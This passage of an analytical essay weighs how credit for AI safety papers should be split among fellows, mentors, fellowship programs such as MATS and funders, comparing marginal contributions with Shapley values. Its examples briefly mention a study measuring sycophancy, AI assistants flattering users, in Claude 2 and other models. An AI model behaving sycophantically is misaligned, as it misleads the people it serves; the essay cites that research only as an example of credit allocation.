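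David Duvenaud gave feedback on the draft, and Perez supervised the project and helped design all the experiments. One sentence credits the remaining 14 authors with feedback, or with models, infrastructure and other contributions that made the experiments possible. If credit is split equally among all authors, these 14 people together get 74% of it and Tong gets 5%. A reader of the statement might well give Tong a quarter of the credit, and that change alone would raise MATS's total for the four papers from 0.81 to about 1.

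The contributions of the 14 still matter, however. Tong's tests used assistants that outsiders could also use, including GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, but the second half of the paper depended on Anthropic's internal models. For example, Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's preference model, which scores possible answers during training, to pick the best of up to 4,096 responses. They also measured sycophancy while Claude 2 was in training. A colleague who spent only a day giving them access may still have been essential to the paper.

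*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) doesn't follow the usual author order of fellow first and mentor last. Its first author, Turner, is a MATS mentor, and its last is Monte MacDiarmid of Anthropic. Affiliations are no more reliable, because the paper lists only one of its three fellows, Mini, under MATS. It lists Thiergart under MIRI, a research institute in Berkeley, and Udell as an independent researcher, so a search for MATS affiliations would miss them both.

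A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that re-expresses a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features, which are easier to interpret than individual neurons. In the sparse autoencoder paper, Huben and colleagues say that earlier work by Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge motivated theirs. Sharkey is also the paper's last author, so harmonic weighting gives him 9% of the credit, which seems low for someone who had helped to develop the approach.

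Programs could get better numbers by asking the authors. Each author would privately estimate everyone's percentage, and the program would report the median for each person. Asking authors only about their own shares would be less useful because the answers often add up to more than 100%. If Leila claimed 60% of her study, the mentor 40% and Tom 25%, the total would be 125%. Dividing each claim by 1.25 would give them 48%, 32% and 20%, but would reward whoever exaggerated most.

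### What mentors contribute, and what it costs them

Mentors often contribute most before a fellow starts. Rocket and colleagues report that in the winter 2023–24 program, mentors most commonly shaped their fellows' projects, while some assigned topics or offered a list. A mentor may need only an afternoon to choose a good question, which can save months of work on a bad one. Mentors also suggest methods, notice errors and read drafts. A group of mentors at New York University promised each project a weekly one-hour meeting and detailed comments on drafts. A well-known mentor's name on a paper may also bring it more readers.

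Mentors gave very different amounts of help. One fellow praised a mentor's "incredible insight and research instinct". Another met their mentor for 20 or 30 minutes a week near the end, mostly to report progress, and did the project largely alone or with help from others. If both mentors were last authors, the two author lists would look the same.

Program staff can take over part of a mentor's job. In autumn 2023, MATS tried having a staff member hold weekly check-ins with Perez's fellows and send him the notes. Perez said the notes added "almost all of the value" of his own check-ins. A research manager who does this may have a real effect on a paper but will rarely be listed as an author. The median mentor in the next MATS program said that research management had helped them accomplish 10% more and gain four productive hours.

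Mentoring takes time from mentors' own projects, and by a rough calculation that time could be worth more than the fellow's stipend. The median fellow in winter 2023–24 had a mentor who spent two hours a week communicating with them, or 20 hours over the ten-week program. Mentors who said that research management had saved them time valued that time at an average of $690 an hour, based on what they would have paid for the research management. At that rate, the mentor's 20 hours were worth $13,800, compared with a stipend of $12,000 for ten weeks at $30 an hour.

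The mentor's time may therefore have been worth about as much as the stipend. The hourly value is probably too high, because mentors may have been willing to pay for benefits other than the hours saved. But the figure of two hours a week leaves out time spent selecting fellows and reading drafts.

The benefits mentors mentioned most often were helping new researchers, gaining experience as mentors, advancing AI safety in general and advancing their own projects. Far fewer mentors than expected found that the program had advanced their particular research agenda. Rocket and colleagues attribute this mainly to first-time mentors' high hopes for a ten-week program. On average, mentors thought their mentoring had improved by 18%.

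Rocket and colleagues also asked mentors for the biggest thing that had happened because they mentored at MATS. One named a project on benchmarks for interpretability that would not otherwise have been done. Another named "the whole line of steering vectors", the subject of the activation engineering paper. A third expected that two fewer people would have had a place on this kind of fellowship without their mentoring, but added that those two might not have been their own fellows. Adding two places to the program does not mean that this mentor caused the papers written by the two fellows they supervised.

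Ryan Kidd of MATS has called mentors, not fellows, the program's main client, and considers strong mentors much rarer than strong fellows. If he is right, a count of fellows' papers measures only part of what MATS does. When MATS recruits a fellow who lets a mentor complete an idea that had been on hold for years, the mentor benefits as much as the fellow.

### When the host runs the fellowship

Anthropic runs the Anthropic Fellows Program and hosts its fellows, so there is no need to divide credit for a paper between program and host. Anthropic can also track the output of both fellows and mentors. It could compare what its researchers publish while mentoring fellows with what they publish at other times. MATS would have to collect this information from dozens of employers.

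The arrangement makes it harder to separate the program's purpose from the company's interests. One critic objected that two of six papers from a single round were not mainly about safety. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* shows that models that reason step by step sometimes do worse when they reason for longer. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduces a way to train models on tasks without labelled answers. The critic thought this method would mostly make models more capable.

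A defender of the program accepted that about one project in six might end up outside safety and that another might serve both safety and other purposes. Research often changes direction, and the defender asked whether fellows who found something interesting after months of work should leave with nothing to show for it. The defender estimated that around 5.25 papers' worth of work out of six was aimed at safety. So the round could count as six papers, 5.25 or four, even though nobody disagreed about who wrote them.

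Another participant in the argument held mentors, rather than fellows, responsible for the choice of subject, because junior people who want a job are unlikely to overrule someone more experienced. By that reasoning, mentors also deserve much of the credit for a well-chosen question, even if they do little of the experimental work.

A separate program provides a partial check because it can turn down mentors. MATS considers how much a proposed mentor's research agenda would reduce catastrophic risk and what trusted experts think of it. A company that picks its own employees as mentors can apply the same test, but it has a commercial interest in the result.

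### One paper, nine organizations

Huben and colleagues list four affiliations: EleutherAI, MATS, the Bristol AI Safety Centre and Apollo Research. They also thank three funders: the Long-Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and AI Safety Support, which funded Cunningham's time at MATS. OpenAI donated credits for its models, and the cloud company CoreWeave provided EleutherAI's computers. In total, nine organizations have some claim to credit for the five-author paper.

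These claims differ in strength. Training one of the paper's autoencoders took less than an hour on a single graphics processor, so the authors could probably have found the computing power elsewhere. The credits from OpenAI paid for language models to describe thousands of features and test the descriptions, which would have been slow work for people. According to the acknowledgements, Cunningham "was greatly helped by the MATS program". All nine could truthfully report that they had supported the paper, but readers would need to know what each had provided to judge how much it contributed.

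Some support doesn't show up in a paper's author list. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* quotes a 2025 fellow who says the program had "a big counterfactual impact" on *Deep Ignorance*, a paper about removing dangerous material from the text used to train language models, and on its dissemination. Advice from a research manager, visiting speakers and other fellows persuaded the author to concentrate on getting the work to people at leading AI companies.

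This claim is specific and plausible, but it mostly concerns who read the paper. The fellow does not say that *Deep Ignorance* needed ERA to exist. ERA's contribution might matter more than that of some co-authors if a company changed how it trains models after one of those conversations, but it might have made very little difference if nobody at the companies acted on the paper. ERA also chose which of its fellows' comments to publish. It could describe its role accurately by listing the paper under "advice on dissemination" instead of counting it among the papers fellows wrote in the program.

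### Credit and counterfactual impact

Even if everyone agreed on who did the work, they could still disagree about what each contributor made possible. Suppose a mentor, a fellow and a program together produce a paper worth 1. Without the program, the fellow would have to work in the evenings, and the paper would be worth only 0.4. Without this fellow, the program would send the mentor another applicant, and the result would be worth 0.6. The mentor alone would write a short note worth 0.2. Any group without the mentor would produce nothing, because nobody else has the idea.

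A contributor's marginal contribution is the value of the result minus the value that would have existed without them. Here it is 1 for the mentor, 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for the fellow and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 for the program. All three figures are correct, but they add up to 2, twice the value of the paper, because each is calculated as if the other two contributors were already in place.

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides credit for a paper into shares that add up to 1. Each contributor's share is the value they add when they join, averaged over every order in which the contributors could join one at a time.

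| Order of joining | Mentor adds | Fellow adds | Program adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor, fellow, program | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Mentor, program, fellow | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Fellow, mentor, program | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Fellow, program, mentor | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Program, mentor, fellow | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Program, fellow, mentor | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

The mentor gets more than half because the project couldn't have happened without the mentor's idea. The fellow gets the least, despite perhaps having done nine-tenths of the work, because the program could have found someone nearly as good. A low Shapley value measures how easy the fellow would have been to replace on this project, so it doesn't show an employer that the fellow is a weak researcher. A contribution statement is a much better guide to what the fellow can do.

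Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, argued in a 2019 essay that people trying to do good should generally use Shapley values instead of marginal contributions, partly because marginal contributions count the same benefit several times when every contributor is necessary. They can also miss the benefit completely when contributors can replace one another. If Newton had never lived, Leibniz would still have invented calculus, and vice versa. Each man's marginal contribution is therefore close to zero, although calculus would have come later if neither had lived. Shapley values give each of them half the credit.

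Fellowships that would take each other's fellows pose the same problem for a funder who assesses each one separately.

One difficulty with Shapley values is the amount of information they need. With three contributors, someone has to estimate what seven groups would have produced. The sparse autoencoder paper has five authors and nine supporting organizations, which makes 14 contributors and 16,383 possible groups. Most of the estimates would be guesses about situations nobody has considered, such as CoreWeave and Ewart working without anyone else.

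The results also depend on who counts as a separate contributor, even when everyone does the same work. When the fellow, mentor and program in the example count separately, the mentor and the program have Shapley values totaling 0.83 and the fellow has 0.17. If the mentor and the program belong to one company, as at Anthropic, and the company counts as a single contributor, its value is 0.8 and the fellow's is 0.2. If the program is instead independent but can do nothing without its one funder, and the funder counts as a fourth contributor, the program and the funder get 0.18 each, or 0.37 together, compared with 0.27 for the program when the funder isn't counted. The fellow's share falls to 0.15.

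### Which measure suits a funding decision?

A funder deciding whether to support a program should normally judge it by its marginal contribution. Suppose the program's part in the invented paper costs $30,000, and the funder's best alternative produces equally good research for $80,000 a paper. If the mentor and fellow would go ahead without the program, the grant raises the value of their work from 0.4 of a paper to 1. The funder gains 0.6 of a paper for $30,000, or $50,000 per paper, which is less than the alternative costs, so the program is worth funding.

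Using the program's Shapley value of 0.27, the funder would calculate a cost of about $112,500 per paper and turn the program down. But spending the $30,000 on the alternative would produce only 0.375 of a paper, so the funder would end up with less research. The Shapley value gives the mentor and fellow part of the credit for what the program adds. That may be fair, but it doesn't change how much research the money would produce.

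This argument assumes that the other contributors will go ahead. Sempere's worry is justified when several funders make that assumption at once. Suppose separate funders pay $70,000 for the mentor's time, $25,000 for the fellow and $30,000 for the program. If the paper is worth $80,000, the marginal contributions of the mentor, fellow and program are worth $80,000, $32,000 and $48,000 respectively. Each grant looks worthwhile, but together the funders pay $125,000 for an $80,000 paper. If they had used Shapley values, all three would have declined to fund it.

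Even if the three funders used Shapley values, they could still turn down a worthwhile project. If the mentor and the fellow cost only $10,000 each, the whole project would cost $50,000 and be well worth funding. But the program's Shapley value would be about $21,000, less than its cost of $30,000, so its funder would decline. The three funders would do better to discuss the project together, compare its total cost with its total value, and check whether a cheaper version without one of the contributors would be a better deal.

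MATS already uses marginal reasoning when it can't fund all the fellows its mentors want. In winter 2023–24, it allocated places by how much one more fellow would add for each mentor. Rocket and colleagues explain that an experienced mentor's fourth fellow might take priority over a less experienced mentor's first, but a new mentor's first fellow might be worth more than an experienced mentor's eighth. A mentor's share of the credit for past papers would help little with this decision, because even the best mentor has limited time for additional fellows.

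The program's marginal contribution is the right figure for a funder considering one more cohort, because most mentors already have salaries and host organizations. That figure should allow for what the mentors would otherwise have done. A funder that pays for much of the field could count the same paper more than once if it credited each grant with everything that would have been lost without it and then added up the results. Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy), for example, funded MATS, supported Huben during the work on sparse autoencoders, and paid for some of the computing behind the sycophancy paper. Such a funder can avoid double counting by estimating what all its grants achieved together, and using marginal figures only to decide which grant to expand or cut.
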